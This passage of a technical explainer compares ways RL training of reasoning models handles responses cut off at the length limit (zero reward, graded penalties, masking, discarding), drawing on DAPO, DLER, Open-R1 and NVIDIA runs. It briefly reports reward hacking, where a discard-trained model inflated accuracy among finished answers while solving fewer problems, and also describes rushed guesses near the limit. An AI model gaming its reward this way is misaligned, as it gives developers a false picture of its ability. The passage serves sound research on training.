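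The original GRPO formula divides by response length, which weakens the penalty most for unfinished responses because they are the longest in the group. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, each token of an unfinished response gets a quarter of the push it would get in a 2,000-token response with the same advantage. A zero reward therefore discourages overrunning less than the weight *a* suggests. Dividing by length doesn't weaken masking or discarding, since they give the tokens of unfinished responses no push.

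## What happens when unfinished responses are scored as failures?

Unfinished responses get a zero by default, so scoring them as failures takes no extra code. Models trained this way soon learn to finish more often. The drawbacks vary between experiments, partly because of how the training code spreads one zero over thousands of tokens.

### Which tokens take the blame

GRPO gives every token of an unfinished response the same negative advantage. The model never wrote the end token, so the penalty can encourage stopping only indirectly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives how the update changes the model's scores at a single step. Before it draws a token, a model gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the drawn token had probability p and the reward is −1, the update lowers that token's score in proportion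 to p(1 − p). It raises the score of each other token in proportion to p times that other token's probability.

In the middle of a calculation, a model might give 90% to the word it writes, 9.99% to an alternative and 0.01% to the end token. Penalizing the response then lowers the written word's score by 0.09 units and raises the alternative's by 0.09, but raises the end token's by only 0.00009. The end token's probability still grows a little, because the written word loses some of its share. If the model had written the 9.99% word instead, nearly all the freed probability would have gone to the 90% word, and the end token's probability would have fallen slightly.

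So the penalty, fortunately, does little to teach a model to stop in mid-calculation. Much of the push to finish comes from correct responses, whose positive advantage makes the end token more likely in the places where they ended. The penalty helps by discouraging words that start another round of work, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". *DLER* reports that these words tend to be more frequent in longer responses. A wrong response that finished makes stopping less likely, because its end token is penalized along with its other tokens.

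Some of the penalty also cancels out, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all the responses to a problem open with the same sentence and every token has the same weight, the updates to that sentence cancel. The net penalty falls on text that the unfinished responses do not share with the correct ones, including any text beyond the length of the longest correct response.

### How averaging changes the penalty

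In practice, tokens often have different weights. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, distinguishes methods that average within each response, methods that average over all the tokens in a group, and methods that do not adjust for length. The last kind can still divide every response's sum by the same fixed number. To compare the three kinds, take a group with three correct responses of 2,000 tokens each, three wrong ones of 4,000 and two unfinished ones of 8,000.

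| How the code averages | Weight per token, correct | Weight per token, wrong | Weight per token, unfinished | Unfinished responses' share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then across the eight | 1/16,000 | 1/32,000 | 1/64,000 | 40% |
| Over all tokens in the group | 1/34,000 | 1/34,000 | 1/34,000 | 57% |
| Fixed divisor of 8,000, then across the eight | 1/64,000 | 1/64,000 | 1/64,000 | 57% |

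The first row is the original GRPO formula. It gives every response equal weight regardless of length, so 8,000 tokens of repetition receives no larger a total penalty than a 4,000-token response with a wrong answer.

*DAPO* averages over all tokens in the group. It argues that a model learns too little from good long responses under the original formula, which also fails to suppress gibberish and repetition in bad ones, so length and randomness grow unhealthily. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends a fixed divisor, such as the length limit. The two corrections give the same relative weights within a group but differ between groups, because under token averaging one very long response lowers the weight of every other token in its group.

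The division by response length is older than GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found it in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, and suggests that it may come from pretraining code. In pretraining, every sequence fills a context of fixed length, so the divisor is constant.

Removing the division by response length seems to affect the length of failures more than accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With the original formula, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. The corrected formula made incorrect responses substantially shorter, but it also removed the division by the standard deviation, so removing the length division may not explain the whole reduction. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise observed that incorrect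 responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were much longer than correct ones under per-response averaging.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO, where the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance, but more serious in GSPO, a variant that computes probability ratios over whole responses. Token averaging raised *DAPO*'s accuracy on the 2024 AIME only from 41% to 42%. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps without either division scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard formula. That difference is no more than the variation between two runs of the same method.

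### Finishing comes first

He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They set the limit at 8,000 tokens and gave unfinished responses a reward of zero. They averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so each token in a long failure counted as much as a token in a short response. At the start of training, about 40% of responses hit the limit.

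Over the first 100 steps, accuracy on the training problems rose, mainly because the share of unfinished responses fell sharply. Accuracy among finished responses dropped steeply during those steps and then began to recover slightly.

This drop can happen even if the model reasons as well as before. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses finish at first, and 42 of them are correct. After more training, another 30 finish, and 12 of those are correct. Accuracy among finished responses has fallen from 70% to 60%, but the overall success rate has risen from 42% to 54%, and none of the earlier responses has got worse. The newly finished responses are probably attempts at harder problems, so we would expect more of them to be wrong. But rushed answers would produce the same curve, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the averages that He and colleagues report.

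By the end of this stage, the model's average response on the 2024 AIME had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, even with a larger limit of 32,000 tokens, and its accuracy stayed comparable to the original model's. After comparing the zero reward with masking and discarding unfinished responses, He and colleagues kept it for their final models.

The same adaptation appears at a smaller scale in the *PAEC* experiments, where Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of its responses hit the limit at first, but that share fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the 720 steps.

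A model can apparently gain a lot just by delivering an answer in the required form. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and gave a reward of 1 for any properly formatted answer, right or wrong. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 36.6% to 51.6%. Rewarding correct answers instead brought it to 53.0%. The two runs were almost indistinguishable for roughly the first 15 steps, and responses in both became shorter over the first 30.

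Finishing is only one part of good format. This model also evidently knew a lot of mathematics already, so the result may not carry over to models that don't. Xin and colleagues found a wider gap with a Llama model, which reached 30.4% with only format rewarded and 38.7% with correctness rewarded. Still, a fast early rise in reward is weak evidence of better reasoning when many responses start out unfinished.

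### A penalty that starts before the limit

A hard cutoff treats a correct response that ends one token before the limit as a full success and one that needs one token more as a complete failure. *DAPO* replaces this cliff with a slope. Let L be the length of the response, M the length limit and C the width of a penalty zone just below it. The code adds the following to the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else:

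- 0 if L ≤ M − C
- (M − C − L) / C if M − C < L ≤ M
- −1 if L > M

In the *DAPO* experiments, the maximum length M was 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone C was 4,096 tokens, so the penalty began at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens loses (18,432 − 16,384) / 4,096, or 0.5, so it scores 0.5 instead of 1 if it is correct and −1.5 instead of −1 if it is wrong. A response that reaches the limit without an answer scores −2. A correct answer in the zone scores at least 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

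Right and wrong answers differ by 2 points of reward, and every 1,000 tokens in the zone lower the reward by about 0.24 points. Another 1,000 tokens are therefore worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 12 percentage points. This gives the model a strong incentive to finish, but the penalty grows gradually, so a model that overshoots by a little still gets a better reward than one that overshoots by a lot.

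When *DAPO* added the graded penalty, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 38% to 41%. The test has 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem, averaged over 32 attempts at each. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time in a fixed order, and the version that scored 38% already masked unfinished responses. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether a graded penalty works better than scoring unfinished responses as zero.

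*DLER* more directly compared a hard cutoff with several graded length rewards, keeping the rest of its recipe fixed. The graded rewards changed the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve on the cutoff overall. The cutoff also took less compute, because generation could stop at the limit, whereas some of the graded rewards required responses to run to their end.

The direction of a length reward matters more than its exact shape. Xin and colleagues tested a reward of L/M, the response's length divided by the length limit, plus 1 for a correct answer. A response that hits the limit without giving an answer gets a reward of 1, which is more than any finished wrong answer gets. By step 54, 52.9% of responses were unfinished and accuracy had suffered badly. Their own reward rises up to half the limit and then falls to −1 at the limit, and it kept the share of unfinished responses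 low. A version with straight lines instead of curves also kept performance close to ordinary training on correct answers.

### Using the cutoff to shorten reasoning

Once it was clear that giving unfinished responses zero reward makes models write less, researchers began using it to shorten responses. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) classifies the cutoff as one kind of length reward. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took models that already reasoned at length and trained them further on 2,470 competition problems. The reward was 1 if the text up to the limit contained a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the prompt stated the limit. In the gradual version, the limit shrank from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

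| Model | Original accuracy and length | Limit of 2,000 from the start | Limit shrinking from 4,000 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

The first model had learned its long reasoning by imitation alone, and it lost no accuracy when its responses shrank by two thirds. The other two had already been through reinforcement learning and lost two to three points. Shrinking responses gradually helped the small models but not QwQ-32B, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME held up fairly well until its average response length fell to a certain threshold, then dropped sharply. For each stage, Hou and colleagues chose the version of a model with the shortest responses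 among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had dropped by no more than a tenth, so their method allowed some loss.

One example shows what training cut. The problem asks for the fewest miles a person can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. The original R1-Distill model used 453 tokens to understand the question, and when the software forced an answer after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it gave 40. After training, the model needed only 166 tokens for the same step, which left enough tokens to find the correct answer, 36, by starting later in the month. Across a larger set of responses, words of hesitation became much rarer and phrases that signal checking became slightly rarer, while the share of steps devoted to computation rose.

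The models' responses did not always stay within the training limit. The R1-Distill model, whose training ended with a limit of 2,000 tokens, still averaged 5,631 tokens per response on the AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still reason deeply on hard problems. It may also mean that training had little effect on such problems, because hardly any responses to them finished in time to earn a reward.

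*DLER* met this difficulty when it trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At the start, all 16 responses to nearly half of the problems earned zero, mostly because they were unfinished, so the model learned nothing from those problems. Later, all 16 responses were correct for about 40% of problems. These were easy problems with short solutions, and the model settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When the code replaced both kinds of problems with ones that had mixed results, responses first shrank and then grew again to use the available tokens.

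With plain GRPO, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept falling as *DLER*'s responses got shorter. The full recipe, which also changed how the code normalises advantages and how far it may raise the probability of rare words, cut average length from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens and kept accuracy on that test at about 55%. The cutoff therefore does not have to reduce accuracy. But when the same team trained a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with a 6,000-token limit, its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team blames the public training problems, which may have been too easy for that model. Averaging part of the change back into the original model restored the score but made responses somewhat longer.

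### Does the penalty punish sound reasoning?

*DAPO* raises the main objection to a zero reward, which is that sound reasoning can get a bad score merely because it is long. He et al. had the same worry, but the usual reply comes from their results. The model learns to fit its reasoning within the length limit, and the penalty doesn't visibly reduce its accuracy when the limit is later raised.

Group baselines support the reply more than either side has pointed out. If wrong and unfinished responses both earn 0, an unfinished response has a negative advantage only when another response to the same problem was correct within the limit. If none was, all rewards are equal and the update ignores the whole group, so the model is not penalized for reaching the limit. When it is penalized, it has also produced a shorter route to the answer, and any sound steps the two responses share get credit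 from the successful one.

This protection disappears when an unfinished response gets a lower reward than a wrong answer, because the unfinished response then has a negative advantage even if no response in the group is correct. The protection is also weaker when the short correct response was a lucky guess.

A low score is accurate for some unfinished responses because their reasoning is unsound. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), untrained models were tested on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value. They tended to try random expressions until they ran out of tokens.

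The more serious harm of a zero reward is that problems needing more tokens than the limit allows drop out of training, and the model practises on those it can solve briefly. In *DLER*, nearly half of the problems dropped out at first. If users later bring long problems and allow long answers, the model's training may have skipped the cases that matter to them, even though no single update was wrong.

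### Rushed and guessed answers

If an unfinished response gets zero reward, a model close to its limit loses no reward by guessing. The chance that a guess is right depends on the form of the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds once in a thousand times, compared with once in four on a question with four options. A guess that is the only correct response in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, which reinforces the jump to an unsupported answer along with the answer itself.

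The clearest evidence that a tight limit can make a model reason too briefly comes from *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to reason before they make a decision. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,100 tokens per item on the DecisionPivot test and scored 60.4%. Reinforcement learning with a 512-token budget roughly halved its reasoning and lowered the score to 52.9%. Ordinary measures did not reveal the problem, since about 99% of responses finished with every budget from 512 to 3,072 tokens, and accuracy on held-out examples of the training task changed by at most 0.6 points. The developers settled on 3,072 tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model that already reasoned briefly showed no clear change.

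A model that scores lower after shorter reasoning may be guessing, or it may be reasoning carefully but leaving out a step it needed. Either could also explain the rarer self-checks in *ThinkPrune* and the early fall in accuracy among finished responses in He and colleagues' training. None of these experiments measured how often a model near its length limit gives an answer that its own reasoning does not support. One could test this by letting the model continue from the same point with a higher limit and comparing the two answers.

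The effect also depends on what exactly counts as a failure. Hou and colleagues give full reward for a correct answer anywhere before the cutoff, even if the response never reaches its end token. *GlyphBench* (2026) applies the same rule when it tests models. Under this rule, a model can state a provisional answer early and spend the remaining tokens checking it. This protects it against the cutoff with almost no downside, and is more useful than guessing in the last few tokens. But the rule also weakens the incentive to stop, because a response that already contains the right answer keeps its full reward even if it is cut off.

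## What happens when unfinished responses are discarded or masked?

Because a low score can penalize sound reasoning for its length, a developer can choose not to train on unfinished responses. *DAPO* did this and called it "overlong filtering". The code still scores each unfinished response and, as kalomaze points out, counts it in the group baseline. It then removes the response's tokens from the loss, so overlong filtering is a form of masking.

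In the first results, from *DAPO*, overlong filtering raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%, a gain of about two problems out of 30, and made training much steadier. The baseline was ordinary GRPO, in which an unfinished response earned the same −1 as a wrong answer. Of the techniques that *DAPO* added, only dynamic sampling, which replaces problems whose responses all score the same, raised the score by more. But *DAPO* added overlong filtering first, when training still had faults that the later techniques address, so those techniques might have produced some of the same gain without it.

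*DAPO*'s best run, which scored 50%, did not use overlong filtering, according to the documentation of verl, the open-source training library on which *DAPO* builds. Most of the paper's experiments ran without the filter because it was "somehow overlapping" with the graded penalty for long responses, so verl doesn't implement it (*Recipe*, 2025). *DAPO*'s results table presents the techniques as cumulative, so it is unclear which of the scores between 36% and 50% still involve masking.

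verl also lists three reproduction runs, all without the filter. A run with the graded penalty, but without token averaging or dynamic sampling, scored 44%. Adding token averaging brought the score to 50%, and adding dynamic sampling as well brought it to 52%. The corresponding scores in the paper are 41%, 42% and 50%. Differences in software and hardware may explain why the reproductions did better, but a model can clearly reach this level without masking.

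Kalomaze argues that the graded penalty and the filter do different things. The penalty changes the reward, so a short correct answer scores higher than a long correct one and the model learns to write less. The filter leaves the reward unchanged and skips the update on unfinished responses. When the two are used together, a masked response still lowers the group's mean reward. Suppose a group has three correct responses at +1, two wrong ones at −1 and three unfinished ones. If the unfinished responses score −1, each wrong answer is 0.75 below the mean. If the penalty lowers them to −2, each wrong answer is only 0.375 below it. The penalty then has no effect on the masked responses it was applied to, and training discourages wrong answers less. Kalomaze adds that many public implementations copy the filter but leave out the penalty, which removes the main pressure to write less.

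### Three treatments side by side

He and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 16 responses per problem, and changed only how they treated unfinished responses. One run gave these responses zero reward, one masked them and one discarded them. They hoped that leaving out unfinished responses would make the model answer better within the limit, whereas a zero reward might only teach it to write less.

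| | Zero reward | Mask | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unfinished responses | fell sharply | fell less | rose steadily |
| Accuracy among finished responses | dropped sharply at first | dropped sharply at first | kept rising |
| Accuracy over all training responses | rose | rose | fell |
| 2024 AIME with 32,000 tokens | same | same | same |

Discarding raised accuracy among finished responses, as hoped, but more and more responses ran into the limit, and the model solved fewer of its training problems overall. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. The three runs also fall in the order expected from the weights on finishing. About 40% of responses were unfinished at the start, so masking keeps roughly 40% of the push to finish that a zero reward gives, and discarding keeps none.

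The extra length of the discarding run's responses did not improve its accuracy on the 2024 AIME. All three models scored the same with a 32,000-token limit, where truncation is rare. If the discarding run had taught its model to reason more thoroughly, and the 8,000-token limit had only hidden the benefit, that model should have scored higher than the other two.

The model trained with a zero reward reached that accuracy with much shorter responses. When He and colleagues raised the length limit for the next stage of training, the model's responses grew longer again and its accuracy improved, so the early pressure to be brief had not permanently limited it.

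This is good evidence against discarding, but weaker evidence that masking is useless. It comes from one model and the first stage of training, and a test of 30 problems could miss a difference of a point or two. He and colleagues also suspect that the discarding run learned less because fewer of its responses contributed to each update. If so, some of the disappointing result at 32,000 tokens comes from a shortage of training data.

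Accuracy among finished responses can mislead outside reinforcement learning too. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a model that learned by imitating a teacher model. Its accuracy among finished responses rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, yet at one checkpoint 65.3% of its responses to a set of problems hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, so at most 34.7% can have been correct. One response that hit the limit was to a problem that asked for four integers given the sums of their pairs. The model listed cases in prose, a habit it had picked up from the teacher, and was cut off in the middle of an expression.

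*Phantom Gains* interprets this as a model that still had the ability but ran out of room. Looking only at finished responses would have shown a large improvement, while the overall score alone would have made this training method look like the most harmful in the study. The finishing rate explains the difference and takes no extra work to record.

### Does masking remove the pressure to finish?

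Kalomaze's broader objection is that training only on finished responses creates selection bias. Users see all of a model's responses, including the long ones, so the model improves on a sample that differs from what its users see. Kalomaze writes, "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." The damage should be greatest on hard problems, which need the longest reasoning and so lose the most responses.

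*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* similarly notes that choosing responses by their reward can make updates less noisy but can also bias them, because the remaining responses no longer represent what the model writes.

Selecting responses by length may not even make a model write less. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tried GFPO, which filters responses by length for this purpose, and could not reproduce the shortening. Kalomaze's argument may explain why, since an update doesn't discourage long responses that were filtered out of it. But a single failed reproduction can have many other causes.

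But "absence of pressure" describes discarding better than masking. In He and colleagues' masking run, accuracy over all responses rose while accuracy among finished responses fell. Overall accuracy is accuracy among finished responses multiplied by the finishing rate, so the finishing rate must have risen. The pressure to finish came from the group baseline, which unfinished responses lower, giving correct responses a larger advantage.

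Kalomaze counts this as an additional bias, because the code compares the remaining responses with an average that includes the masked ones. The calculation is inconsistent, but that inconsistency kept the model trained with masking finishing its responses. Removing unfinished responses from the average as well would make the calculation consistent, but masking would then be the same as discarding.

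The selection-bias argument also depends on users facing roughly the same limit as the model did in training. If a user allows 64,000 tokens, scoring a response cut off at 8,000 as a failure also biases training, towards short responses. That kind of bias caused a 30-point loss in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiment and no loss in He and colleagues', so its effect evidently varies a good deal between set-ups. Where the effect is large, a developer has to choose between two biased treatments, and kalomaze's argument is not enough to determine which is worse.

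Besides keeping cut-off responses as failures, kalomaze suggests using a graded penalty alone or first fine-tuning the model on its own shorter responses. Fine-tuning first avoids much of the dilemma, because masking causes little distortion when the model rarely reaches the limit.

### The Open-R1 runs

The other argument for masking is that it keeps training stable. Much of the public evidence comes from Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to openly reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning models. lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, logged runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems.

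With ordinary GRPO, response length grew sharply midway through a run. Using each batch for four updates instead of the default one made the model learn faster but made training less stable. Masking then made the four-update runs mostly stable, and lewtun later called it essential. Even with masking, the model still failed to finish one response properly. It reasoned in an orderly way about dwarves, hats and teacups, but its conclusion turned into a long chain of hyphenated words that showed no sign of ending.

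Masking can make runaway responses harder to notice. Hugging Face's trainer records average entropy, a measure of how random the model's choice of words is, but leaves out masked responses. The entropy curve can therefore look steadier as soon as a developer turns masking on, even if the runaway responses are as bad as before.

The number of updates per batch may explain why masking helped in Open-R1 and *DAPO* but not in He and colleagues' experiment. Each update changes the model, so later updates on the same batch use text generated by an increasingly outdated version. Open-R1 went through each batch four times, and *DAPO* divided each batch into 16 parts and made an update with each, whereas He and colleagues made two updates per batch. Unfinished responses contain many outdated tokens, and lowering the probability of thousands of them may destabilize training.

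None of these experiments tested that explanation, although lewtun also wondered whether overly aggressive updates caused most of the trouble. If that explanation is right, a narrower remedy would be enough. Hugging Face's trainer offers one, taken from DeepSeek-V3.2, that masks a response only if its advantage is negative and the model has since moved far from the version that generated it. An unfinished response from the current model would still count as a failure.

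Stable training did not guarantee a better model. In a new Open-R1 run with masking, the training reward rose, but scores on AIME and MATH-500 improved and then declined. Kalomaze suspects that masking caused the decline, since a model that gets no training on its longest responses could well become worse at hard problems. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* describes a similar pattern in programming, with a quick rise followed by a fall when every unfinished response was masked.

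However, the Open-R1 log offers several other explanations, and kalomaze concedes that too many things varied to prove the point. There was no matching run without masking. The run also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and it rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers.

The training problems seem to have mattered a lot. When lewtun removed the easier ones, the decline became milder, although one of these runs failed to learn the format and began producing very long responses. With *DAPO*'s set of competition problems, the reward and the test scores improved together. The log contains no record of a change to the masking in these runs. If masking stayed on, it cannot have caused the decline by itself.

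The Open-R1 team later settled on another explanation, which kalomaze quotes. They reported that raising the number of problems per batch from 32 to 128 eliminated the collapse. Kalomaze reads their graphs as showing that stability did not simply improve with batch size. In one set of runs, a batch of 64 remained stable while a batch of 128 appeared to be declining.

Even if the team is right and larger batches fix the problem, masking could still be a cause. Masking reduces the number of responses in each update, and a larger batch makes up for some of that loss.

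These results provide little evidence for choosing a default setting. Hugging Face's trainer now has an option to mask unfinished responses, which lewtun had listed as a planned feature. The documentation recommends it for stability, citing *DAPO*, but the option is off by default.

### When too few responses reach the update

Masking does the most harm when unfinished responses are common. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few graphics cards, describes a run that stalled after Verma turned on Hugging Face's masking option. Guides recommended the setting, but many of the model's responses were long for good reason and regularly hit the length limit, so masking removed most of the batch. The reward went flat, and the loss curve didn't show why.

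Verma explains that too few responses remained in each group to provide the differences in reward that GRPO needs.

To calculate how fast the comparisons disappear, suppose that each problem gets eight responses, half of the finished ones are correct, and every response is equally likely to finish. If unfinished responses get zero reward or are masked, a group is useful when some but not all of its responses are correct. If they are discarded, a group is useful only if its finished responses include at least one correct and one wrong.

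| Finishing rate | Useful groups, zero reward or mask | Useful groups, discard | Finished responses per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 98% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 4 |
| 20% | 57% | 31% | 1.6 |

When 90% of responses finish, how the unfinished ones are treated hardly affects the amount of usable training data. When only 20% finish, discarding the unfinished ones loses nearly half of the groups that would have been usable if they had received a zero reward. Masking keeps those groups, but only one or two responses in a typical group contribute to the update.

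Verma's explanation fits discarding more closely than masking. In a group with one correct response and seven unfinished ones, the correct response gets an advantage of +2.65 if the unfinished responses count in the baseline, so the model still learns from it. If they are discarded, the correct response has nothing to be compared with and its advantage is zero. Verma gives no figures for the run, so it is hard to tell how much of the stall came from groups with no reward differences and how much from having less text to train on.

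The effect of masking also depends on how the code averages the loss. He and colleagues' formula divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, including those in masked responses, so the update becomes weaker as more responses go unfinished. Hugging Face's default divides only by the tokens that count towards the loss. If a group has 18,000 tokens in finished responses and 16,000 in unfinished ones, masking under this default gives each remaining token 1.9 times its former weight. The update keeps its strength but depends on fewer responses, which makes it noisier.

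To fix the problem, Verma raised the length limit until the good long responses could finish. Verma considers masking safe when truncation is rare and abnormal, but advises against it when normal reasoning often reaches the limit. In the failed run, masking had hidden the fact that the limit was too short. A longer limit takes more memory and time.

Turning masking off would take fewer resources, and Verma also suggests this for models that reason at length. It doesn't help when no response to a problem reaches a correct answer in time, because all the rewards are then zero. *DLER* encountered the resulting shortage of training signal without any masking, and replaced such problems.

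Training can also use unfinished responses if they contain more than one answer. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) puts several problems in each prompt and rewards each response for the number it solves. Suppose the length limit cuts off all four responses in a group after they have solved zero, one, two and one problems. The average is one, so the response with two correct answers gets a positive advantage and the response with none gets a negative one. If each prompt had only one problem and every response were cut off before its answer, all four advantages would be zero. Discarding unfinished responses would lose the comparison between partly solved batches, and masking them would keep it out of the update.

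Because of such cases, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* recommends recording the share of groups whose accuracy rewards differ, and warns against relying on the average reward or the share of unfinished responses alone. Hugging Face's trainer already logs something similar, the fraction of responses in groups whose rewards are all equal. With masking, this number can be misleading. A group with one correct response and seven masked ones has unequal rewards, so the fraction leaves it out, even though seven of its eight responses do nothing to train the model. To catch a run like Verma's, a developer also has to watch the share of unfinished responses.

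## How does the best treatment depend on the length limit and the stage of training?

The most thorough comparison of masking and penalising found almost the opposite of Verma's advice to mask unfinished responses only when they are rare. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* describes how NVIDIA researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and finally 32,000 tokens, and tried both treatments at each limit. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were unfinished at the start, masking gave clearly better results. Its advantage was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost gone at 24,000, and at 32,000 penalising did better.

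At each limit, both runs started from the model that masking had produced at the previous limit. The table gives percentage scores after the 32,000-token stage. LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming-contest problems, and v6 is newer than v5.

| Treatment and test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, 32,000 tokens | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
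| Penalise, 32,000 tokens | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Mask, 64,000 tokens | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Penalise, 64,000 tokens | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

Penalising also made responses more concise, which probably explains part of its lead at 32,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the lead on the AIME shrank to 0.6 and 0.3 points. The standard deviation of such a score is about 0.7 points on the 2024 test, so the two models were about equal in mathematics. On the newer programming problems the lead stayed at 3 points, even though this stage of training used only mathematics. Developers of another model, DeepCoder, had suggested that masking helps a model use a longer limit later. In these tests the masked model gained slightly more from the longer limit in mathematics, but its scores were still lower.

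The result at 8,000 tokens conflicts with that of He and colleagues, who saw no benefit from masking at the same limit with a similar model. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* made only one update per batch, so outdated tokens can't explain why masking helped there. The choice of problems might explain it. The 8,000-token stage used fairly easy questions, which DeepSeek-R1 mostly answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, so many unfinished responses may have been wordy attempts at problems the model could solve. The two teams may also mean different things by masking. NVIDIA's phrase, "mask the whole sample without assigning any reward", could mean discarding the sample.

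### The unfinished share matters more than the number of tokens

NVIDIA's next recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), masks unfinished responses at a limit of 24,000 tokens, where the earlier comparison had found hardly any difference. This time, 30% to 50% of responses were unfinished at first, and the developers feared that a zero reward would punish long reasoning on hard problems too heavily and cause a sharp drop in accuracy. After about 100 steps, the unfinished share had fallen to around 15%. When they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, only 5% to 10% of responses were unfinished, and they switched to a zero reward to keep responses within the limit. The best treatment at a given limit can therefore depend on how much the model writes.

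The best treatment also depends on how many tokens the task needs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives unfinished responses zero reward when training a model to follow precise instructions, such as staying under 200 words. Long training on such instructions had made the model use far more tokens than ordinary chat requires.

The formulas given earlier suggest why masking loses its advantage as more responses finish. Masking in effect values every unfinished response at q × a, the model's average reward. That value is 0.36 if 60% of responses finish and 60% of those are correct, and about 0.67 if 95% finish and 70% of those are correct. When the limit exists only for convenience in training, the right value is the share of unfinished responses that would have been correct with more room. This share probably falls as the limit rises, because responses that still haven't finished after 32,000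 tokens are more likely to be hopeless attempts or loops. Masking therefore assigns unfinished responses a higher value as the limit rises and more responses finish, even though the right value is probably lower.

This reasoning is consistent with Verma's experience. Masking had removed most of Verma's batch, whereas 70% of the responses in the NVIDIA experiment were still used in the update.

### How many unfinished responses are loops?

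In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and its base version, which was trained only to predict text, on mathematics with several length limits. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000. At the higher limit, models trained with masking also wrote longer responses than those trained without it.

A response counted as a loop if a backward search from the cutoff found repeated text above a set threshold. Loops made up a larger share of the unfinished responses at 20,000 tokens than at 8,000, where more of the responses were long but sensible reasoning. This fits the NVIDIA results, since masking spares good reasoning at a short limit but mostly spares loops at a long one.

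Some of the unfinished responses had already given the correct answer and earned a reward of 1. Training on these responses makes both the solution and the rambling after it more likely. Masking removes this undeserved reward, but so would giving zero reward to any response without an end token.

Liu and colleagues also tracked what share of the fine-tuned model's unfinished responses were loops. Over the course of training, this share grew without masking but fell and stayed low with it. They suggest that masking helps a model learn when to stop, because training no longer treats unfinished reasoning as wrong.

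However, the share of loops among unfinished responses can fall even if the model gets no better at stopping. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are unfinished and 10 of these are loops. If masking adds 30 unfinished responses with sound reasoning, loops fall from 50% to 20% of unfinished responses, although their number stays at 10. This could easily have happened at 20,000 tokens, where masking made responses longer. Measuring loops as a share of all responses would avoid this problem.

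According to Liu and colleagues, masking at 8,000 tokens encourages shorter responses. This is surprising, because masking normally gives a model less incentive to finish than a zero reward does. Masking could have this effect if many unfinished responses had earned a reward of 1 for an early answer. Otherwise, the tight limit is more likely to be the cause.

### Masking only some unfinished responses

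If loops deserve a penalty and interrupted reasoning doesn't, the training code should try to tell them apart. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* does this in a method called MicroCoder-GRPO, designed for programming. It sets a response's advantage to zero only if all of the following hold:

- the response has reached the length limit
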